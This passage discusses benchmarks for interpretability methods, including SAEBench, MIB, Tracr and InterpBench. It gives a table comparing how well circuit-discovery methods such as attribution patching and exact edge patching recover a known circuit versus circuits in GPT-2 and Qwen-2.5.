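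SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) compares sparse autoencoders. Developers had usually judged them by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. SAEBench added practical tests, such as whether features separate different concepts, and found that better reconstruction did not reliably improve the results of those tests.

### Do built-in results carry over?

Like the EPFL suite of logic circuits, MIB has natural examples, an unknown best answer and a public leaderboard. Tracr and InterpBench are more like Cong and Minkovich's constructed circuits. MIB includes both kinds of test, so one can see whether their results agree. The second column of the table gives the chance that a method ranks an edge in the known circuit above an edge outside it. The other two columns give CMD on the indirect-object task.

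| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
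| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Results on the known circuit partly agree with those on the trained models. The method in the first row leads on the known circuit and does well on both trained models. Exact patching does badly on the known circuit and on Qwen but has the best score on GPT-2, so rejecting it based on the known circuit would have been a mistake for GPT-2. Information flow routes, which look for similar vectors in connected components instead of patching, find the known edges fairly well but do little better than chance on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it was slow, so they ran it on fewer prompts. The comparison also includes only one known circuit, which is a small sample.

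Other evidence suggests that trained models are harder. Geng and colleagues found that KL divergence picked the worse circuit in 18 percent of pairs from trained language models but only 9 percent from InterpBench, using signals from other prompts. They caution that the tasks and models differed as well. Only the compiled circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests. The results don't show whether researchers had not yet found the right circuits in the trained models or whether those models don't confine a task to a small, separate circuit.

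Supporters of built-in circuits can reply that no other test has a known answer. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so MIB can't show whether its leading methods find the right one.

In hardware design, critics objected that the constructed examples were unrealistically hard, so a program's failure on them was weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary designs. Circuits built into neural networks are probably unrealistically easy test cases, so a method's failure on them is more informative than its success, as long as the method and the reference answer use the same kind of patching.
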